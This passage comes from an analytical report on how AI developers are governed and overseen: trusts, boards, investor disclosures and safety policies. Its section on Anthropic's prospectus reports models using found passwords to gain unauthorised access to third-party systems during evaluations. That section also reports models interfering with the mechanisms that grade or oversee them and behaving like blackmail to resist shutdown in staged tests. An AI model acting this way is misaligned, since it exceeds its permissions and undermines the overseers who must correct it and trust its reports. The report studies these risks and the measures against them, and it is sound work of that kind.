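The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct authority over models than any other body at either company. Stokel-Walker describes an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general under which the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore act because it considers a rule too weak, without having to prove that the company broke one.

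Ordinarily, however, management decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To intervene, the committee has to oppose a decision that management has already made or is about to make, and has commercial reasons to defend.

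Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. This could help them learn about problems early, but it also means they are supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which might have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she doubted that directors with both roles could ignore the prospect of huge profits. OpenAI has made two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, observes the commercial board without a vote.

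Fried is more sceptical of the arrangement. Gioino quotes Fried as saying that OpenAI's directors are not really more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, although Fried doesn't expect the present ones to do anything drastic. Fried worries in the paper about what zealous directors might cost investors, which is the opposite of this section's concern. But Fried also predicts that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement. The committee's authority depends on that agreement, so it will last only as long as the state officials are willing to hold OpenAI to it.

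### Founders without a trust

Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet have nothing comparable to the trust or the foundation. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have a similar arrangement. Elon Musk dominates SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's, which spreads it across seven people.

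These founders could ignore investors who wanted faster growth, but nothing would require them to. Founder control can also shut out investors who want more caution, as happened at Meta. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised such issues at annual meetings. If those shareholders had been able to win a vote, Meta might have acted sooner.

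Anthropic's structure has this weakness as well as the protection, because its public shareholders couldn't force the company to be either more or less careful. The seven founders can at least disagree with one another, and the trust chooses most of the board, so Amodei has more people to persuade than Zuckerberg or Musk does.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and owns all of it. DeepMind's leaders tried for years to get a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Demis Hassabis can still argue within Alphabet for a delay, but no published rule lets Google DeepMind insist on one. No Chinese developer is known to have given an outside body the power to insist on a delay.

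### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their strongest power once, when they dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. The board gave in and reinstated him four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

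Accounts differ on whether the board dismissed Altman over AI safety, so this may not be a case of investors defeating a board that wanted to slow down. An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety. Gioino describes the dismissal as reportedly in part about safety, and Fried believes the directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI. The review is better evidence of the cause than press reports from the time, although OpenAI's own board commissioned it. Some former directors testified in 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against the company, that Altman had misled them.

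The crisis is still relevant to safety even if the review is right. A board can hold back a dangerous model only if the chief executive tells it the truth about the model, so a complaint about candour also concerns the board's ability to oversee the company. The crisis also showed that formal control has limits. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled them, but they backed down because the company would have lost its staff, whom Microsoft was ready to hire. Employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a reported valuation of $86 billion.

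OpenAI's current structure does little about this problem, because the foundation can still dismiss a chief executive and employees can still leave. Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty, with larger sums involved. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's employees at an estimated $232 billion, and each founder's at more than $20 billion. A founder who gave away 80 per cent would still have more than $4 billion.

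Fried and Reiter argue that attempts to protect a mission in this way tend to backfire. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Seven American states withdrew pension money from Unilever. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which was the result the directors had been trying to prevent.

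This is thin evidence about AI developers. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have tried such a structure, and one of them, Anthropic, hasn't yet had a public fight between its trust and its investors. A boycott also differs from a delayed release, because a board can explain a delay to customers and staff by publishing test results. But both episodes suggest that directors who surprise the people they depend on are likely to lose. A body that wanted to stop a model would have a better chance if it relied on a limit that employees and investors had accepted in advance.

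### Going public and staying private

In September, Altman postponed OpenAI's listing, while Anthropic went public in November and raised $81.3 billion. On the day of the offering, Amodei argued that a stronger financial position would make it easier for the company to do the right thing.

This argument has some merit, because a company with more cash can survive a longer delay, and shareholders who can never hold more than 49.9 per cent of the votes cannot demand terms as SoftBank did. Tallarita worries that a daily share price makes the cost of caution visible. If a delay hurts profits, the price will fall, and investors will have a reason to press the company. With so few votes, they would have to do so mostly by selling shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce its employees' wealth. The shares rose when Anthropic disclosed its training delay,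 but a single day in a company's first weeks on the market is little evidence of how investors would react to a delay that lost the company a quarter's growth.

OpenAI avoids that scrutiny, and the quarterly results that come with it, by waiting to list. Altman told a conference in the week of Anthropic's listing that the rivalry between developers was "a bad thing" and that more caution was needed. But a private company still needs money and must raise it from a small number of funders who can bargain for conditions. The delay is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI feels less commercial pressure, whatever Altman's reasons for it.

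The listing did make Anthropic more open. In early October loops complained that the agreement governing the trust was secret, and later that month Anthropic filed it with the prospectus, along with the founders' agreement and many of its financing contracts. OpenAI is not yet required to file such documents. Aprill complained that outsiders can hardly tell how well a company like OpenAI is governed, because it has to publish so little.

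### When staff object

Employees see a model's faults before any trustee does, so these structures work better if staff can warn others. At least some Anthropic staff can do so publicly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had left the company, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years, and said that the company had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

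Team leaders at companies about to sell shares rarely say this in public. But such warnings may not change what the company releases. Coxon left, Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, and the listing went ahead on schedule two months later.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that all three rejected this explanation and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that he regarded this communication as part of his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

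Outsiders can't settle who is right without the findings of OpenAI's investigation. A company that handles dangerous information needs rules about sharing it, and safety researchers could break them. But the researchers also wrote that they feared the affair had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, and this could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them. It would seriously hamper the safety committee, which can halt a model only if somebody tells it what is wrong.

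### What these bodies have stopped

Both companies have delayed or restricted models, but there is no public record of the trust, the foundation or the safety committee forcing them to do so.

| Body | How it could stop a system | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Through the directors it elects | No known order; may have supported the delay of Claude Mythos |
| Anthropic's founders | As managers, and through their votes | Restricted Mythos and postponed training its next model |
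| OpenAI Foundation | By replacing directors | None against a system; its board dismissed Altman in 2023 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | By halting a release | No known halt |

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is the best evidence that the company's structure can limit investor pressure. In April 2026 the company restricted access to Mythos after tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to general customers, and kept Mythos for selected partners. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic hold the model back, but he added that they believed the company was ahead of its rivals at the time. The structure would face a harder test when the company was behind.

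Amodei cites the Mythos delay as one of several decisions that cost Anthropic money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks circumstances forced several of these decisions. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin had listed counterexamples, such as dropping the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When talks collapsed in February 2026, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal is a clear example of a developer declining to extend its systems' reach despite serious consequences, but the known accounts credit management, not the trust.

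These bodies may influence companies without issuing public orders, since trustees can persuade executives in private and executives may drop a plan because they expect an objection. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model until it met certain conditions, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee restrains OpenAI in private or never objects. OpenAI could publish the number of releases the committee has delayed without revealing anything useful to competitors.

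The purposes of these bodies are also too broad to establish when a system has too much reach. The purpose of Anthropic's trust refers to responsible development, and the agreement behind OpenAI's committee refers to safety and security. One provision in Anthropic's charter before the listing came closer, requiring that the trust receive notice before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But that provision concerned who holds the model, not what accounts, money or machines the model can use.

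The committee's power to halt a release has a similar gap, because customers can raise their agents' spending limits even when OpenAI has no new model for the committee to review.

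## What investors are told about the risk and what they ask for

Investors have a financial interest in everything a developer's agents do, including things a safety committee may never hear about, such as a customer raising an agent's spending limit. They could press the developer to track its systems' reach if they knew enough to ask and wanted to. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is the best source on what a developer tells investors, because OpenAI's filing is still confidential and Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratories sell no shares of their own.

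### Why companies list risks

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks of buying them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over an important falsehood or omission, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Including a warning therefore helps protect the company. Suppose a developer's agents open unapproved credit accounts for thousands of customers, and its shares fall by a fifth. If the prospectus included the warning "our agents may exceed their permissions", buyers would struggle to argue that they hadn't been told. The company could have included that warning without believing the problem was likely or doing anything to prevent it.

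Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Regulators don't vouch for these lists, and Anthropic had to state on its filing's cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had not judged the document's accuracy.

In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for describing security problems as only a possibility when, they alleged, it already knew of a flaw in its Google+ social network. A company that has had an incident therefore takes a legal risk by presenting it as hypothetical. Frank warnings can also create legal risk. An unsigned article on the website The State of AI argued that if Anthropic wrote frankly about extinction, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a document conceding the danger, while mild language would contradict what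 Evan Hubinger, who works there, had said in public.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing (28 per cent). They take up about 38 of 277 pages (14 per cent) in the filing from SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Those 38 pages also cover risks from SpaceX's rockets and satellites. Length is a poor measure of concern, though. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate, and Anthropic's longer list could reflect greater worry, greater candour or more cautious lawyers.

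### What Anthropic disclosed about reach

The most informative disclosure came from Anthropic, which reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, an outside partner had misconfigured the tests, so the models were connected to the open internet although their instructions indicated they were not. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic notified the affected parties and suspended certain evaluations and some of its riskier training environments.

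Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is somewhat reassuring, but power-seeking doesn't require a separate goal. The purchasing agent in the earlier example opened its credit account to keep the stockrooms full. A model that collects credentials it has no permission to hold has extended its reach, even if every step is aimed at completing the test.

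Anthropic also reported incidents in which models, including its own, tried to interfere with the mechanisms that grade or oversee them. It admitted that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic said that AI models had already resisted shutdown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic said AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist shutdown. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the concern was about future systems and that Anthropic did not allege such behaviour by Claude today. Mills's account seems more likely, because Anthropic had published results of this kind from staged tests in 2025.

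The other disclosures mostly describe what might happen. On autonomy, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Mills adds that agents might work faster than people can review what they do. Replication gets less attention. The passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* lists "replicated" alongside misuse and weaponisation among the ways advanced systems could become catastrophic. The word could mean that a model copies itself or that a thief copies the model, and these call for different precautions.

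Anthropic's warnings about research and testing bear on whether it could enforce a limit. Besides warning that progress could outpace its safety measures, it told investors that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, CBS News reports. In a draft that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic called models' potential awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still open accounts at a customer's office. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic called the decision on whether a model is safe enough to release a judgement call that it could get wrong.

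Investors are told about granted reach mainly as a question of who is liable. Anthropic warned that customers could sue it over an agent's actions even when they had configured or supervised the agent themselves. It added that the law is unsettled when an automated system creates a binding obligation. If the purchasing agent signed a ruinous contract with the manufacturer's full permission, Anthropic might still be sued.

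Investors can learn from these warnings that models have exceeded their permissions, but not how often this happens per thousand tasks. The warnings also omit how many accounts or how much money customers have let Claude control, and what total Anthropic would consider too large. The September draft gave no figure for safety spending and described the returns on it as unclear. In the same draft, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*, Anthropic said it believed the market would reward trustworthy systems. Investors could use figures on failures and spending to judge which of these statements to believe.

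Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic overstated or understated the danger. Mills writes that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes in a prospectus. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both can be right, because Mills is comparing the document with other prospectuses and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That statement would be true whether the chance were one in a billion or the 10 to 25 per cent that, according to Nolan, Dario Amodei has given as a personal estimate.

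### How investors responded

Investors bought shares despite the warnings. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold far more shares than it had originally planned, even at $83 a share, which was above its target range. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital was an early investor, said the firm had requested $5 billion of shares, the largest request in its 20-year history. Large investors often ask for more of a popular offering than they expect to get, so the request may overstate what Altimeter wanted. It is still better evidence than a remark on a podcast, because Altimeter might have had to pay for the shares it requested.

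The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had argued that investors would demand a substantial discount if the companies' safety claims were true, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Anthropic sold its shares for less than the $92 that Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, thought they were worth. But underwriters normally set an offer price below what they expect shares to trade for, so the gap of about 10 per cent needs no special explanation. The risks Khan named in The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) were slower growth, the cost of building and running models, and competition.

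Other analysts also focused on the business. In the Morningstar interview *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes said that a very high valuation would require durable revenue, profit margins of 70 per cent instead of an estimated 44, loyal customers, and cash left over after paying for the next generation of computing. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, treats the spread of Claude Code as the company's main protection against competitors, because customers have built it so deeply into the systems they use to test and release software that a rival's better model wouldn't easily displace it. On this view, the reach customers grant an AI system is an asset to its developer, and a developer that reduced it would become easier to replace.

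The shares then swung widely. They reached $115.10 on 19 November, the first day of trading, and closed at $97.17. By 25 November they had fallen to $73.85, but five days later they closed at $106.45, a rise of 44 per cent, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause was "not immediately clear" when the price first fell below $83. SpaceX's shares had also jumped after its listing in June, then fallen below their offer price before recovering. The swings look like ordinary trading in a newly listed company, and nothing suggests that they followed news about the safety of Anthropic's models.

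### Why a share price says little about extinction

An investor who believes that AI may kill everyone still has no reason to demand a discount on Anthropic's shares for that. Suppose a share will be worth $110 in a year and a government bond will pay $105, provided anyone is alive to collect. If *p* is the chance that nobody is, the average payoffs are

$$(1-p)\times\$110\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-p)\times\$105$$

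When *p* is 10 per cent, these fall to $99 and $94.50. The share still pays about 5 per cent more than the bond, as it does whenever *p* is below 1, so selling the share to buy the bond offers no protection. Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's own bonds, which would be as worthless as its shares if everyone died.

The investor could spend the money now instead of saving it. If enough people did this, all investments would become cheaper and interest rates would rise. But many other things affect interest rates, and Anthropic's shares would not become cheaper relative to other investments.

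Palihapitiya's argument works better for disasters that people survive, because Anthropic's shareholders could then lose everything while bondholders elsewhere still got paid. But the effect on the share price could be too small to notice. In the earlier example of a declined safeguard, the chance of disaster was 0.3 per cent, which would take 25 cents off an $83 share. On 24 November the price fell by about 40 times as much within a few hours. A more capable model might also raise both expected profits and the danger, so news of it could push the price up even as the risk grew.

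Share prices respond more visibly to spending. Chip shares fell after Amodei called for slower development, as part of a wider drop in which the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, lost more than $600 billion over two days. Hindustan Times reports that the index recovered after Amodei and Sam Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less, although enthusiasm for a new Meta product also helped.

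### Shareholder proposals and activist campaigns

Shareholders can make more specific requests by submitting proposals for a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, but a large vote in favor can embarrass a board into acting. Four votes in 2024 show some of what shareholders wanted to know about AI.

| Company | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May | A board committee on the human rights risks of AI | About 10% |
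| Meta, May | A yearly report on misinformation spread or created with generative AI | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June | A similar report on misinformation | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December | A report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | About 36% |

The totals at Meta and Alphabet understate support among outside shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61 per cent of Meta's votes, so the proposal would have failed even if everyone else had backed it. If Zuckerberg voted against it and all the other shareholders voted, about 44 per cent of them were in favour. The same calculation gives about 37 per cent at Alphabet, where the founders held roughly 51 per cent of the votes. At Anthropic, a proposal that the founders opposed would also fail, because their special share carries a majority.

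None of the four requests was about autonomy or loss of control. The misinformation reports would have covered influence over people, but mainly through users' actions with AI tools rather than through what a system does unprompted. Amazon's committee could have chosen to examine agents' permissions. Four votes from 2024 can't show what shareholders asked for in the next two years, when agents became much more capable. Ballots are also an incomplete record of what shareholders want, because companies can keep some proposals off them. In November 2025 the SEC's staff said that, for the following season, they would stop ruling on most requests from companies to exclude proposals, which left companies freer to exclude them.

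Activist investors, who buy a stake in a company and campaign for changes, pushed in the opposite direction in 2026. Dixon, Ryan and colleagues describe three campaigns in *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*. In February Starboard Value told the travel company TripAdvisor that its pace of change was unacceptable and that it should deploy AI faster. Elliott Management made a milder demand, that the London Stock Exchange Group explain its AI strategy better. In March Irenic Capital Management urged Snap, the social media company, to cut costs, arguing that AI "can and should replace many existing roles". A month later Snap announced it would lay off 16 per cent of its full-time staff and use more AI. The timing suggests that Irenic had some influence, although Snap may already have been planning the cuts.

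These activists were pressing companies that use AI, not the frontier developers. Their demands still matter for granted reach, because an agent that takes over an employee's work usually needs at least some of that employee's access. A company rushing to satisfy an activist has less time to decide which logins the agent doesn't need.

Dixon and colleagues also report a survey of more than 300 institutional investors. When asked about companies' AI strategies, the investors ranked contribution to revenue as the most effective measure and faster AI-related growth than competitors as the most important reason to invest. The communications firm Edelman Smithfield ran the survey. It advises companies on dealing with investors, so it benefits if investor activism looks urgent. The firm expects investors to ask more often whether boards have the expertise to oversee AI's risks.

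### Questions asked in private

Large investors ask most of their questions before they buy, in meetings and during private due diligence. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, was taking questions from potential investors before the prospectus came out. 0dev's summary, *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Lists Public Resistance to AI as Key Risk*, lists the subjects as competition, pressure on margins from open-source models, and infrastructure delays. This evidence is thin because the summary is unsigned and a few reported questions can't show what else investors asked.

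Some investors publish what they expect of companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, issued expectations on AI in 2023 that emphasise accountable boards, transparency and robust risk management. These standards are general enough that a company could meet them without counting the accounts its AI agents control.

The demands that investors are publicly known to have made of AI companies and their customers mostly concern growth, costs, misinformation and data. None of the reported terms of Anthropic's or OpenAI's funding makes the money conditional on limiting what agents can do. Investors may still ask about autonomy in private. Amazon and Google employ people who could question Anthropic's engineers in detail, and neither company has reason to publish the answers. Anthropic also redacted some contract terms. A survey asking investors whether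 they had requested figures on unauthorised access, and whether they had ever turned down a deal over the answer, would be much better evidence than their public silence.

### Foundations and governments

Foundations that fund AI safety want to reduce risk rather than earn a financial return, and one of them used a grant to gain influence at a developer. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then entirely a nonprofit. The foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, including a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the money.

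The foundation got a seat on OpenAI's board for $30 million, while Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and has no board seat there. A foundation is unlikely to get such terms now. SoftBank alone has put more than 2,000 times as much into OpenAI, so a $30 million grant wouldn't give the company much reason to listen.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. His example shows that a funder can invest in a frontier developer because of concern about AI risk, but it doesn't show that the investment made Anthropic limit its systems.

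Foundations now mainly fund work done outside the developers. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research, including work on how to control models that may not be trustworthy. METR, which examined how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, relies largely on donations. Foundations can help fund the measurements that investors haven't publicly demanded, but a developer has to give researchers access, and donors can't make it act on the findings.

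Governments have mixed motives, but unlike shareholders, they have to deal with harm to people who never bought the product, which gives them a reason to pay for safety research. The British government funds the AI Security Institute, whose researchers have built tests of whether models can copy themselves to new machines. In 2025 the institute also launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment and control, with Anthropic among its backers.

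Governments also want powerful systems for their own use. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction. After Anthropic refused, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but that an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

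## What developers' safety policies say about autonomy and influence

Developers have written some limits for themselves, though investors have not publicly asked them to limit what agents can reach and the bodies that oversee developers have no numerical limit to enforce. A safety policy is a published framework in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and says what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one by December 2025, and some laws now require such policies.

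### How a safety policy works

Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which describe things a model might become able to do, and use tests to estimate whether it can do them. If it can, the developer must have a safeguard in place, and someone decides whether that safeguard is good enough to proceed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High", and while still developing one that reaches "Critical". For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI sustain, for several months, a pace at which a model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

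OpenAI first runs automated tests. If a model reaches a score set in advance, the company's Safety Advisory Group can order a closer study, for example by outside experts, before it judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards. As described earlier, management makes the final decision.

All of this depends on being able to tell when a model has reached a threshold, which Anthropic found harder than it had expected.

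### Replication and AI research in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a model capable of autonomous replication would automatically have triggered a stricter level. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt only more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made this change because it had chosen replication as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and because it no longer thought the abilities it first had in mind called for the stricter level. That reasoning was plausible for the models of 2024 but is less convincing for models that can break into other companies' systems. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, still has neither a threshold nor a checkpoint for replication.

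In its place, the October 2024 revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, and in March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them. The higher threshold was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

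On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic abolished the lower threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case.

The change saved Anthropic little work at first, although the timing looks bad. Anthropic had already promised to report on the sabotage risk from each clearly more capable model, and it published the Opus 4.6 report with the February determination. The change mattered more for later models, because Anthropic no longer had to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

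### The current thresholds

Version 3.4 has two thresholds that are relevant to the reach of AI systems. One covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It applies when people rely heavily on systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The systems must also be plausibly able to carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems working inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety.

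This is the only threshold in the policy that depends on the access people have given a system as well as on its capabilities. But Anthropic doesn't say how much access is "extensive". The company promises to describe the systems' capabilities, propensities and monitoring in its public reports when the threshold applies. It recommends that all frontier developers go further and make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage.

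The other threshold is for automated research, and a developer's models can meet it in either of two ways. The first is if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost, say, $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for at most $5 billion a year would qualify.

The alternative condition is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at twice the rate that would occur without significant help from AI, and at twice the best sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

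Doubling is more demanding than it sounds, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate has to deliver what two normal years would:

$$(3\times3)^2=81$$

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled the pace of research but other sources of progress ran out, so that capabilities improved no faster than before. In that case, the existing trend might just continue. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, and Anthropic admits the threshold has been hard to define. It also means AI systems could take over most of the company's research, with all the access to code and machines this requires, without crossing the threshold.

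### The commitment to pause

Until version 3.0, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company would have to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Version 3.0 removed this language.

The commitment already had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace it to the first version of the policy, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version went further, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to argue to the US government for regulation. Many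 people still took the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every frontier developer does, so if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

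Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. Its tests had not produced the clear warnings it had hoped for. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory studies didn't establish that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Such evidence was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act, especially when the US government was more interested in competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

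Version 3.0 replaced the commitment with several weaker ones:

- Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments.
- A Risk Report every three to six months assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it believes the benefits justify the risks.
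- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that meets the automated-research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their protections and delay if it has to.

Anthropic's old and new policies both let it continue in a close race against careless rivals. Under the old policy, it started from strict safeguards and had to announce that it was lowering them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. The main difference is that the old policy made continuing more embarrassing, which matters because companies keep voluntary promises in large part to avoid embarrassment.

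Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing, whereas a report in which Anthropic admitted high risk would attract much less attention. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken theirs without becoming more open in return. Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic could have made some undemanding promises, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for the release of very capable models. They say that, by its own logic, it should also have campaigned harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals since September partly address this last complaint.

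They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind; kept the promise but used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its models; or dropped the promise and explained why, which they think was the best option. They also credit Anthropic with keeping its existing safeguards and with explaining its decisions about internal models in a structured way, which no other frontier developer did.

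Part of their defence was that they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, so they were less worried than other critics. If well-informed outsiders did not expect Anthropic to keep the commitment, it was never strong evidence of restraint.

### Whether competition explains the change

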